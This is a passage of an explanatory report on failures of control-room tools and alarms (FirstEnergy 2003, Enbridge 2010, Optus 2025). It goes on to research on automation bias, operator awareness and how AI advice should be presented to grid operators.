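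The line was back in service by the time of both calls, so its breaker positions would have looked normal. But AEP had an exact time for an event that was missing from FirstEnergy's log. A working log would have contained it, so the gap was the real clue. FirstEnergy's operators discussed this among themselves with some concern at 14:51, but dropped it because they had no evidence in their own control room.

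Three major lines then touched overgrown trees and failed, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41, while carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings. Around 15:35 more calls came in. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant reported that the meters were swinging, and a FirstEnergy operator concluded that the trouble must be "somebody else's problem". A colleague told the IT staff at 15:42 that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers", 88 minutes after the alarms stopped and 70 minutes after AEP's first call.

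Some of the outside reports were wrong or out of date. A tree-trimming crew that had seen one of the faults named the wrong line, and FirstEnergy's screen correctly showed power flowing on that line. At 15:36 the region's reliability coordinator phoned to warn about the possible loss of a line that had failed four minutes earlier. An operator who judged each call separately could find something wrong with several of them.

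The line from Sammis to Star failed at 16:05:57 while loaded to more than 120% of its rating, and after that no one could control the spread of the blackout. FirstEnergy had not cut any demand. The Task Force calculated that cutting 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before the line failed would have prevented the spread. Before 15:41, a cut of 500 to 1,000 MW would have kept the line in service.

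Working alarms might not have saved the grid. AEP had working tools and saw an overload coming at about 15:35, but the 350 MW cut in scheduled power transfers it requested would hardly have helped. FirstEnergy's operators had never trained for such an emergency on a simulator. They lost most of their time to act because the alarms failed, and nobody can say how well they would have used it.

### What the reliability coordinator could see

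MISO, FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, received FirstEnergy's correct data all afternoon and might have caught the error. But its alarms named a breaker without naming the line it belonged to. An operator had to look up the line and then, unless MISO specifically monitored that line, which monitored group of lines it affected. Clicking on the alarm did not bring up this information. MISO's staff did not learn until that evening, from the breaker log, that the first line had failed.

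At about 12:15, MISO's state estimator gave a bad result because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected this and had a good contingency analysis by 13:07, but went to lunch without switching the automatic five-minute runs back on. Staff noticed at about 14:40, but the estimator then failed again because another line had tripped at 14:02 and the model still showed it in service. At 15:09, a MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer working on the problem that this line was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes on the problem before a call to PJM settled the matter. Contingency analysis ran successfully at 15:41, and automatic operation was back by 16:04.

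The Task Force contradicts itself about whether MISO's contingency analysis was working. In its main text, it describes the analysis as effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. But in a separate box, citing an interview at MISO, it reports that the analysis showed several hundred violations at around 15:00, some of them on FirstEnergy's system, and that MISO discussed these with PJM.

The main text is more convincing. It rests on a timed sequence of failures and repairs, and the investigators' own simulations found no such violations on FirstEnergy's grid until the first line failed at 15:05. The clocks may explain the difference. The timestamps on MISO's phone recordings were 53 minutes behind Eastern Daylight Time, so "around 15:00" by MISO's clock could mean shortly before 16:00, when the tool was working again. This explanation is a guess, and the Task Force does not offer it.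 If the box is right, MISO's problem was closer to the one at Milford Haven, with a useful warning lost among hundreds of others. Either way, the investigators found no sign that MISO acted on the violations.

### Marshall, Michigan, 2010

An Enbridge oil pipeline broke near Marshall at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. The company ran the pipeline from a control room in Edmonton, Canada. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, shows that the tools there worked. Within five minutes, the operator had received several pressure alarms and a severe alarm from the leak-detection software, which had detected a large imbalance in the volume of oil.

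The specialist who interpreted the leak software attributed the alarm to column separation, in which a bubble of vapour forms and the pipe is not full of liquid. This was a reasonable first thought, because the line had had three such episodes in the previous 12 months, according to Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*. A pipeline safety expert told the same outlet that an estimated 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false. The alarm then cleared by itself, as it always did once oil stopped flowing. The operators took this as a sign that all was well, while the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero.

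At the spoken handover to the night shift, the incoming operator and one of the incoming shift leads heard nothing about the leak alarm. The night shift restarted the line at 4:04 a.m., and a new leak alarm appeared eight minutes later. Enbridge's rules required the operator to stop pumping if the bubble had not closed within ten minutes. That rule came from a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, according to the NTSB (quoted in The Tyee, 2012). Staff in the same control room had mistaken the rupture for column separation and instrument error, and had pumped oil into the broken line for more than an hour.

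The night shift pumped for 59 minutes, partly because a draft procedure allowed more time. The operator was pumping in about 396,000 gallons an hour, while the terminal at the far end had received 71,062 gallons since the start. Enbridge's staff could therefore compare inflow with outflow, a comparison missing from the screens at Milford Haven, but they decided that the missing oil was filling the bubble.

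They could check the bubble theory against the pressure. A shift lead estimated that about 20 minutes of pumping would fill the gap, after which the pressure should have recovered, but it never exceeded 3 pounds per square inch during that restart. When the shift leads consulted a supervisor at 6:35, the specialist called the leak alarm "false", saying the software was unreliable during column separation. But they were still trying to determine whether there was any column separation. The supervisor told them to try again, and they pumped for another 32 minutes.

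Several people had doubts. The terminal operator suspected a leak, but the specialist dismissed the concern. The pipeline operator remarked at the end of the shift that "something about this feels wrong". In the morning, an operator on the next shift found the sudden pressure drop in the previous evening's data, and a shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the line. The manager thought not, saying "We haven't had any phone calls," and agreed to a third restart.

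Residents had made many calls about a smell of gas or oil since 9:25 the previous evening, but to the local 911 centre. Firefighters searched and found nothing, and dispatchers told later callers that someone had already investigated. The control room learned of the rupture at 11:17 a.m., when a gas company worker who had seen oil in a creek rang Enbridge's emergency line. Staff closed the valves a minute later. The two restarts had released 81% of the roughly 843,000 gallons spilled.

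### Australia, September 2025

At about 12:30 a.m. on 18 September 2025, engineers from Nokia, a contractor to the Australian mobile operator Optus, began upgrading a firewall. They took it out of service without moving its traffic elsewhere. Ordinary calls switched to another route automatically, but calls to 000, the emergency number, did not. For almost 14 hours, about 75% of emergency calls from the affected regions failed. *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage*, from Michael West Media (2025), reports that two deaths were related to calls that did not connect.

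Optus's board commissioned an independent review from business executive Kerry Schott. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post that quotes the review at length, reports that one alert fired at Nokia during the upgrade and another at Optus. Nokia's engineers assumed that the upgrade had set off a false alarm. Optus's engineers opened an incident and asked Nokia whether the alert was related to the upgrade, but nobody investigated further. The alert may well have been related to the upgrade, as the outage was, but staff did not check whether the upgrade was doing any harm.

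The routine displays gave them little help. Engineers who checked the network after the upgrade missed a rise in failed calls, and Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which can hide a severe regional failure. Suppose, for illustration, that the affected regions produce 8% of a network's emergency calls and three-quarters of those fail. The national failure rate rises by only 6 percentage points (0.08 × 0.75), which is easy to overlook if some calls always fail.

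Two days after the outage, Optus's chief executive said that monitoring had shown nothing abnormal after the change, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. The review later corrected that impression with a more detailed account of two alerts. Telstra, which receives the country's emergency calls, noticed nothing either. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that calls from 66 of the 605 affected phone numbers got through on another company's network. Those calls did not stand out because they were spread over 14 hours and a large part of the country.

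Customers alerted Optus's call centres to the outage early in the day, but senior teams remained unaware of it for more than 13 hours, according to a report in The Edge Singapore. Optus has since accepted all 21 of the review's recommendations, according to The Daily Aus' *Optus to adopt all recommendations from independent review*.

The review blames a "lack of care about a critical service" and finds it astounding that staff could overlook alerts because of upgrade work. Surfing Complexity objects that alerts are often ambiguous and that the review never examines why dismissing these made sense at the time. This is a good objection, at least for control room design. If upgrades routinely set off harmless alerts, a company can list the alerts it expects before each job and investigate any others. It could also require a test call from the affected region before anyone closes the job.

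The legal outcome is undecided. ACMA (2026), the communications regulator, has taken Optus Mobile to court, alleging that it failed 1,005 times to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls. That number may be higher than 605 because some people tried to call more than once.

### The three accidents compared

| | FirstEnergy, 2003 | Enbridge, 2010 | Optus, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
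| What the tools showed | No alarms, and no notice that alarms had stopped | Correct leak alarms, almost no pressure, missing oil | Two alerts during the upgrade; only national figures for emergency calls |
| Who had contrary evidence | AEP, PJM, MISO, power station staff | The terminal operator, a morning-shift operator, residents | Customers |
| Why it did not prevail | Operators checked it against a dead alarm system, and rarely shared it | Staff explained each new sign as column separation; residents' calls went to 911 | Staff put the alerts down to planned work; customers' warnings did not reach senior teams |
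| Time before staff recognised the problem | 88 minutes | 17 hours 19 minutes | More than 13 hours |

Only FirstEnergy's operators were relying on a tool that had gone silent. At Enbridge and Optus, people misinterpreted correct alarms as harmless. An AI tool can stop without notice, as FirstEnergy's alarm program did, but it can also misinterpret alarms itself. A program that labels alarms "probably column separation" or "related to planned work" would immediately give operators the mistaken explanations that people at Enbridge and Optus came up with themselves.

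These accident reports cover only cases in which nobody caught the error in time, so they can't show how often operators catch such errors. For example, FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before without causing a blackout, but nobody counted how often an operator noticed and phoned the IT staff. The reports do give good evidence of how information that contradicts a tool gets lost. The remedies below are inferences from that evidence, and the reports contain no tests of them.

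### Making a tool announce its own failure

The Task Force points out that an alarm system can include an alarm for its own failure, but FirstEnergy's did not. The failure shows that such an alarm has to run outside the program it monitors, because a stalled program can't report that it has stalled, and FirstEnergy's backup server inherited the fault. The alarm also has to test the output operators rely on. The checks at 15:08 confirmed that the programs were running, but no alarms were coming out. It has to notify the operators as well as the IT staff.

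A test signal can show operators when their alarms have stopped working. Every minute, a separate computer changes a dummy measurement and checks that the matching alarm appears on the operators' list. If two tests in a row fail, a separate display shows "No alarms since 14:14. Check lines by hand." On 14 August 2003, that message would have appeared by about 14:17, about 15 minutes before AEP's first call and nearly 50 minutes before the first of the three lines failed.

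A company could regularly test an AI tool by running data recorded on an evening with a known overload through a copy of the software and checking whether the warning appears. This would detect a broken program, but not a fault in the live data, which needs its own check. It also wouldn't reveal every kind of overload that the tool misses.

Operators also need to know what to do after a tool fails. Without alarms, FirstEnergy's operators would have had to scan many displays continuously, which the Task Force considers difficult to do well. Under a written plan, one person could be assigned to that job and neighbouring control rooms could be asked to phone in every line trip. If an AI tool that studies the coming evening fails, someone has to do the study by hand, so the control room must keep staff who know how. Failure notices must also be rare. One FirstEnergy operator told investigators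 that the loss of alarms did not surprise him because it had happened before.

A self-test would not have helped Enbridge, whose software was working, and would have helped Optus little, because no tool there monitored emergency calls by region. A tool can report failures only in what it monitors, so operators also need to see what it does not monitor.

### Showing how old the data are

Old data misled both control rooms in 2003. FirstEnergy's charts looked like live measurements of an unusually steady grid. MISO used a program to predict overloads on important groups of lines. After 15:05, the program still included the first failed line as in service, so it predicted no overload from the loss of the next line, which failed at 15:32.

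AI advice should show the age of the inputs that could change it. A single time at the top of the screen would not have exposed MISO's problem, because a calculation that finishes at 15:30 is stamped 15:30 even if it used a line status from 15:00. In the example with lines A, B and C, the advice to shut down a city power station might carry the note "Study finished 15:20. Line C status last confirmed yesterday, 18:00." An operator who read that would have a reason to call the crew.

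The note has to say when someone or something last confirmed the status, rather than when it last changed. A breaker may stay closed for months, and a warning that its status is months old would be useless if the substation confirmed it four seconds ago. The display should also mark any status that does not update automatically. MISO's model had no automatic link to the line that tripped at 14:02, so it would have kept showing that line in service until somebody corrected it.

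### Putting outside reports where the whole room can see them

FirstEnergy's operators received enough information by phone to work out what was happening, but they rarely passed it on to each other. The Task Force calls this the most critical reason for the delay in putting the clues together. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from the transmission operators. Each kept a separate handwritten log, and they had no systematic briefing at shift changes. The room also lacked the large wall diagram that many control rooms have.

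An example with invented numbers shows how much it can matter whether operators tell each other about worried phone calls. In this example, an operator initially puts the odds of a serious fault on the company's own grid at 1 to 20, or about 5%, and a call is three times as likely if there is a fault as if there isn't. One call raises the odds to 3 to 20, or 13%, and the operator may reasonably go on with other work. Four calls raise them to 81 to 20, or 80%. But if four operators take one call each and tell nobody, each stays at 13%. The calculation assumes that the calls are independent, so two calls about the same meter count as one.

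A shared list on a large screen would be enough. Each entry would give the time, the caller, the place, what the caller saw, and who is checking it. It would stay open until someone had explained the report using a source other than the tool in question. Under that rule, FirstEnergy's operator could not have closed AEP's report by saying there were no alarms. Later shifts would also see the open entries. That would have helped at Enbridge, where the night shift's operator started without knowing about the first leak alarm.

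The list works only if reports reach the control room. Optus's call centres needed a direct line to the network engineers for even a single report of a failed emergency call. Enbridge's regional manager treated the lack of phone calls as evidence that there was no leak, without knowing whether callers would reach the company. Before relying on a lack of reports, a control room should find out where the public and the emergency services would call.

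Open reports should appear next to any AI recommendation about the same part of the network. A later section discusses whether a second program should also challenge the recommendation.

### Causes that a better display would not remove

In its own report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC attributed the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, and declined to list the failed alarm program as a cause. FirstEnergy had let trees grow into the space below its lines. Its operators did not routinely run contingency analysis, even after losing a large power station that afternoon. MISO was coordinating a region with tools it still considered under development. Regulators later addressed some of these problems with monitoring rules, which a later section covers.

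The NTSB likewise blames the Marshall spill on "pervasive organizational failures". Enbridge had left six crack-like defects in the pipe after a 2005 assessment, and had trained its control room staff inadequately. At Optus, staff classified the upgrade as having no impact on service, and three Nokia engineers reviewed a procedure without noticing that it lacked the step for moving traffic.

Authority mattered as much as information in Edmonton. During the first restart, the night operator correctly said that the line might be leaking. The ten-minute rule was meant to settle such doubts, but shift leads and a supervisor let the pumping continue. If they had followed the rule, the two restarts would have lasted about 20 minutes in total instead of 91.

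## Why do trained people follow wrong advice?

In experiments, both professionals and students miss errors that they have the knowledge and the instruments to catch. Often other work takes up their attention, or the tool has been right so many times that checking it seems pointless. Accident reports record the errors that nobody caught in time. In an experiment, researchers decide when the tool will be wrong, so they can also count the errors people catch. Researchers still disagree about how much this tendency to miss errors matters in a real control room.

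### When is it reasonable not to check?

An operator who thoroughly checked every piece of advice would have no time left for the grid. A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that the check reveals the error, *H* the harm that catching it would prevent, and *C* the cost of the check, including the operator's time.

In an invented example, a tool is wrong 1% of the time, and a check that costs $100 finds 80% of the tool's errors. If the tool recommends starting the city power station, and wrong advice would waste $5,000, the check saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $40, so the operator can reasonably skip it. If the tool recommends shutting the station down, and a mistake would cost $200,000 on average, the check saves an average of $1,600, so the operator should make it.

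Complacency means monitoring a tool less than the risk justifies. NASA's manual for classifying aviation incidents similarly refers to "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The psychologist Neville Moray argued in *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003) that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even someone who checks as often as they should will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to know how often the person should have checked.

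Complacency usually refers to how people monitor a tool that works in the background, and automation bias refers to how they use its advice, or the absence of advice, when they make decisions. The two overlap, and a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats them as different results of people directing their attention elsewhere.

Deferring to a good tool can be reasonable even when the operator disagrees with it. Suppose the tool's record shows line C in service, but the operator remembers that it is out. Suppose also that the record is right 98% of the time, the operator's memory is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the record is right in 9.8% of all cases (0.98 × 0.10), and only the operator is right in 1.8% (0.02 × 0.90). When they disagree, the record is therefore right about 84% of the time.

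The operator can check by calling the crew on line C. If the crew is right 99.9% of the time, independently of the operator and the tool, and agrees with the operator, the chance that the tool is wrong rises from about 16% to more than 99%. In this example, telling operators to trust their own judgement more would lead to more mistakes, so they need a quick way to reach a more reliable source.

### Missed failures during other work

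Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments testing how well 40 people noticed the failures of an automatic monitoring routine. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe what appears to be the first experiment in more detail. That experiment had 24 participants aged 19 to 43, and nothing in the report suggests that they were pilots.

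The participants used a simple flight simulator on a desktop computer. They kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks, while the automatic routine monitored four gauges and corrected faults. When the routine missed a fault, participants had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. The researchers had told them that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

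Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. In one group, the routine's reliability stayed constant. The routine caught 14 faults per block (87.5%) for half of these participants and nine (56%) for the other half. In the second group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Both groups therefore had the same average number of faults that the routine missed and they had to find.

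The group with alternating reliability was soon catching more than 80% of the faults that the routine missed. The group with constant reliability caught significantly fewer in every block after the first. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off. The constant-reliability group improved, but the alternating-reliability group still did better.

The level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group, where people with seven missed faults to find in each block did no better than people with two. In this experiment, people seem to have stopped looking because the reliability was predictable, whether it was good or mediocre.

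In the other experiment, people only had to watch the gauges. They could plainly see the faults when they looked, so they caught the failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether reliability was constant. This result bears most directly on grid operators, who supervise their tools while phoning field crews and neighbouring control rooms.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem, though. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, and any fault they missed ended after ten seconds. Missing one had little consequence, so ignoring the gauges may have been reasonable, whereas a grid operator has far stronger reasons to check them.

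The 2010 review finds complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. A warning in the manual that "the AI may be wrong" is therefore unlikely to be enough. Training in which the tool is made to fail on purpose is different, and a later section covers it.

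### Following advice against the evidence

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested errors of omission and commission. Eighty non-expert students performed a simulated flight task using gauges that were always right. Half also had an aid that told them about events and recommended responses.

When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had the aid responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

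Airline pilots make similar mistakes. *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports a simulator study of 25 pilots. Pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message, although the other engine indications were normal. Some later remembered seeing supporting signs that had never appeared, so an investigator who relied on interviews would have concluded that they had checked the message.

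Telling some pilots that they would have to account for their decisions had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but this is a correlation. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied how people respond to a poor suggestion they receive before thinking about the problem. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, 30 airline pilots rerouted flights around bad weather using one of three versions of a planning tool. In the first version, pilots drew routes and the computer worked out the consequences. In the second, they could also ask for a route that met conditions they set. The third suggested a route automatically as soon as a problem arose.

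In one case, the computer suggested a poor route because its model did not handle uncertainty in the weather forecast well. Pilots who saw this suggestion at the start were more likely to choose it than pilots who had drawn their own routes. Their comments while thinking aloud indicated that the early suggestion had changed which alternatives they explored and how they judged the evidence.

These pilots were professionals doing a realistic planning task, so this experiment is closer to grid work than the gauge-watching experiments are. Their task resembles the decision about the city power station, where an operator has time to compare options but may stop at the first one that looks acceptable.

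Clinicians also follow some wrong advice. *Automation Bias: A Systematic Review of Frequency, Effect Mediators, and Mitigators* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled several studies of computer advice, mostly from medicine. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with having no advice. At that rate, a clinician who would get 20% of a set of cases wrong alone would get about 25% wrong with wrong advice. This effect is much smaller than the one on Skitka and colleagues' students, and it suggests that trained people reject much of the wrong advice they receive.

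### Speed and awareness in a simulated chemical plant

The experiments above used pilots, clinicians or students at flight simulators. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested AI advice in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Twenty-three people worked without the AI and 25 with it. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and both groups had written procedures on screen.

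The AI had two parts. A probabilistic model identified the fault, forecast the next ten minutes and recommended the action with the best expected result. A second program, trained by trial and error, then chose an exact setting. In the first scenario, the model recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour and the second program proposed 5.6. If that figure had fallen outside the range, the screen would have shown only the range.

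Participants dealt with three fault scenarios. In the first, a tank's automatic pressure control failed, and they had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply itself failed, so they had to switch to a slow backup and reduce a pump's power. The third began with a failed temperature control that only a field worker could repair, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime.

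| Average time in seconds | Without AI | With AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1, first action | 276 | 107 | Yes |
| Scenario 1, correct setting | 339 | 259 | No |
| Scenario 2, first action | 267 | 63 | Yes |
| Scenario 2, correct setting | 361 | 155 | Yes |
| Scenario 3, first action | 190 | 117 | No |
| Scenario 3, correct setting | 788 | 680 | No |

Mietkiewicz and colleagues give no unit for these times, but they are almost certainly in seconds. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that each scenario lasted 15 to 18 minutes and that the simulator logged durations in seconds. The longest average, 788, would be about 13 minutes, which fits within a scenario.

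The AI clearly helped people act sooner in the first two scenarios, but this does not show that they made better decisions. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) analyse the same two groups in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. They explain that the AI could report the cause of a fault before any alarm sounded. Some of the time saved may therefore come from earlier notice. They also found that the groups were nearly equal in how well they recovered the plant and in how serious the consequences were.

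#### Did the AI reduce awareness?

To measure situation awareness, the researchers asked participants three questions during each scenario and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The AI group scored significantly lower overall. Participants also rated their own awareness on a questionnaire after each scenario, and these ratings did not differ between the groups.

One explanation is that people cannot rate what they failed to notice. But *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two groups were asked different questions during the task. People without the AI had to say which of two alarms they should verify first, and later why an alarm had sounded and what they intended to do. People with the AI had to say what its advice was about, and later whether it was clear what they should do and why. The AI group also answered its first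 question as early as the second minute, while the other group usually answered its first around the sixth.

The third question, which was the same for everyone, asked what would now change in the plant and why. The AI group scored significantly lower on it too, so the different wording can't explain the whole gap. But the timing still differed, and the researchers who graded the answers could tell which participants had the AI. Some loss of awareness is plausible, but the study cannot show how large it was.

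Abbas and colleagues found lower awareness in the group with the AI than in the group without it, on both the self-ratings and the questions. They repeat this finding in their discussion, but in their abstract and conclusion they report that the AI increased awareness.

Within the AI group, people who followed the suggestions more closely did have higher awareness scores, which may have encouraged the more favourable conclusion. But the first two questions for this group were about the suggestions, so anyone who had read the suggestions carefully would tend to score well. The correlation doesn't show that the advice improved anyone's understanding of the plant.

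#### Was the advice ever wrong?

The researchers did not deliberately give anyone wrong advice, and Abbas and colleagues treat the AI's settings as "ideally optimal". But the AI was not always right at first. In the second scenario, it first attributed the fault to the valve's control system, and identified the failed nitrogen supply only after checking again ten seconds later. In the third, its first remedy did not work, and it then advised calling the supervisor.

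Neither paper reports whether participants noticed these mistakes before the AI moved on, so we don't know how often they caught them. The study shows that people act sooner on advice that is mostly right, but they might act just as quickly when the advice is wrong.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that awareness fell because people relied too much on the AI, but the researchers' observations of participants complicate that explanation. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many participants preferred the written procedures, and that some used the AI only when they were short of time. Several did not notice its suggestion straight away. Others tried to follow both the AI and the procedures, thought they conflicted, and gave up on the AI.

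The group average therefore mixes people who relied on the AI with people who ignored it. Experienced operators might behave differently from either, because they would know the plant better than students with 30 to 45 minutes of training and would have more to compare the advice with.

### Does more automation cost operators their awareness?

Other experiments support the idea of a trade-off. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. But it also reduced situation awareness and made performance worse when the automation failed.

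The drawbacks were most likely to appear when automation went from helping people interpret information to helping them choose an action. An AI tool makes this change when it goes from reporting "losing line A would overload line B" to recommending "start the city station". This fits the earlier reasoning that an operator who still has to think of an action has one more chance to notice a wrong diagnosis.

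The meta-analysis counted which effects were statistically significant and did not calculate how often people caught errors. It can support a general preference for showing the problem before the remedy, but a grid company can't use it to estimate how many more errors operators would miss if they were given a recommendation.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) question whether the trade-off exists in realistic work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they report that more automation did not produce the expected loss of awareness among licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator. They argue that results from simplified laboratory tasks may not apply to experts who have many sources of information and know their plant well.

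This is serious counter-evidence, because a nuclear control room resembles a grid control room much more than a desktop flight simulator does. Professional operators have habits that students lack, such as comparing instruments and talking through a diagnosis with colleagues. These habits may keep them informed even when a machine does more of the work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The "lumberjack effect" is their name for the trade-off, from the idea that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. They argue that Jamieson and Skraaning chose an unsuitable kind of automation, measured awareness inappropriately and did not measure routine performance. They add that the study may have had too few participants to detect an effect, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the predicted pattern.

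The laboratory experiments show that the trade-off can occur, but the nuclear study gives a good reason not to assume that it will be as large among professionals, so a grid company would need to test its own operators with its own tool. It should measure their awareness and also count the errors they catch, because an operator can follow events closely and still accept a wrong recommendation.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

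*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields to compare people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The first result is evidence against the claim that AI advice generally makes people worse at their jobs. The second shows that a human check does not reliably remove the AI's errors. If people could always tell when the AI was wrong, people working with the AI would perform better than either people or the AI alone.

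The results also depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Together they outperformed either alone when people were better, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse on average than the AI alone, presumably because people overruled good advice as well as bad. A grid operator may therefore help most in unusual situations, where local knowledge matters and the tool has little relevant data.

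Few of these experiments resemble control room work. A typical one gives people a series of separate cases to judge, with no crew to phone and no simulation to run. Operators who can get independent evidence should do better than people who can only compare the AI's opinion with their own, as the example of line C shows.

### A more accurate tool can let through as many errors

If a tool's accuracy is *a* and the operators' catch rate is *c*, the share of advice that is wrong and gets past them is

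(1 − *a*) × (1 − *c*)

A tool that is right 98% of the time makes 20 errors in 1,000 pieces of advice, counting a missing warning as one piece of wrong advice. If operators catch 60% of those errors, they miss eight. A new version that is right 99% of the time makes ten errors, but if operators now catch only 20% of them, they still miss eight.

| Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 | Catch rate | Errors that get through |
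|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| 99% | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| 99% | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| 99% | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 0% | 5 |

The new version reduces the number of errors that get through only if operators catch more than 20% of its errors. But a tool with accuracy above 99.2% would let through fewer than the original eight errors even if operators caught none. The calculation is therefore not an argument against making tools more accurate.

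It is also uncertain how far the catch rate would fall. In the gauge experiment, people caught about the same share of failures whether the routine was 56% or 87.5% reliable. The more reliable routine missed two faults in each block and the other missed seven, so fewer faults got through in total with the more reliable one. The example's fall from 60% to 20% is a possibility that no experiment described here measured.

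However, both of those routines failed every few minutes. A grid tool that gives ten recommendations a shift and is right 99% of the time averages one mistake every ten shifts. An operator might work for weeks without seeing a mistake, and would have little chance to learn what one looks like. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could also be a problem when automation is between 99% and 100% reliable, but they did not test this.

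The severity of uncaught errors matters as well as their number. Suppose one of the old tool's eight uncaught errors would have led an operator to shut down a power station the city needed, while the other seven would only have wasted money. If four of the new tool's eight would have led to such shutdowns, the new tool would be worse even though the total is the same. This could easily happen, because developers have plenty of data for fixing common errors, while errors in unusual grid conditions are harder to find and correct. A company that upgrades its tool therefore needs a new catch rate for each serious kind of error, as well as the new accuracy figure.

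## Should the AI name one action or show options and evidence?

An AI tool that has found an overload can present its finding in at least four ways. In the example with lines A, B and C, it could give a command, such as "Start the city station by 15:30." It could give only a diagnosis, such as "From 17:30, losing line A or B would overload the other." It could rank several remedies, or set out the evidence for and against each without recommending one.

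A command is the quickest to follow, but it leaves the operator the fewest chances to notice a mistake.

### Commands and diagnoses in an icing simulator

The most direct comparison of commands and diagnoses comes from aviation. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated landing approaches, most of them with ice building up on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and nine had a command display that showed what to do about it.

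Ice on the wing and ice on the tail can require nearly opposite movements of the controls, so mistaking one for the other is dangerous. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports that pilots without an aid stalled 30% of the time. Pilots with an aid, which was right 70% of the time, stalled 18% of the time when it was right and 89% of the time when it was wrong. These figures combine the results for the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did the most harm when the display gave it as a command and when the pilot was unfamiliar with the kind of icing.

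At 70% reliability, the aid would lead to stalls in about 39% of cases (0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%), which is worse than having no aid. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to do as well as no aid. This assumes that pilots would check a more reliable aid just as carefully.

Command and status displays both helped pilots when they were correct. A correct command also spares the pilot from having to work out how to respond to the problem. Bragg and colleagues therefore think commands may be better when a pilot must react immediately, even if some of them are wrong. They favour status displays when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences.

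Crocoll and Coury found a similar pattern in a 1990 experiment in which people used an aid to identify aircraft. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid gave it as a recommendation than when it gave it as information about the aircraft. Both results fit the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, in which the drawbacks of automation grew when it began to choose actions.

The icing experiment had only nine pilots per group, and its aid was wrong far more often than a grid company would accept. It is good evidence that a wrong command is harder to resist than a wrong diagnosis, but it can't show how large the difference would be at a grid desk. The operator deciding at 15:00 whether to start the city station has half an hour, so a command's main advantage, speed, matters less.

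### How TenneT's tool offers a choice of plans

GridOptions, TenneT's congestion tool, gives operators several plans to choose from. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes it as one of the first AI-based tools of its kind in a control room and as leaving the operator in full control.

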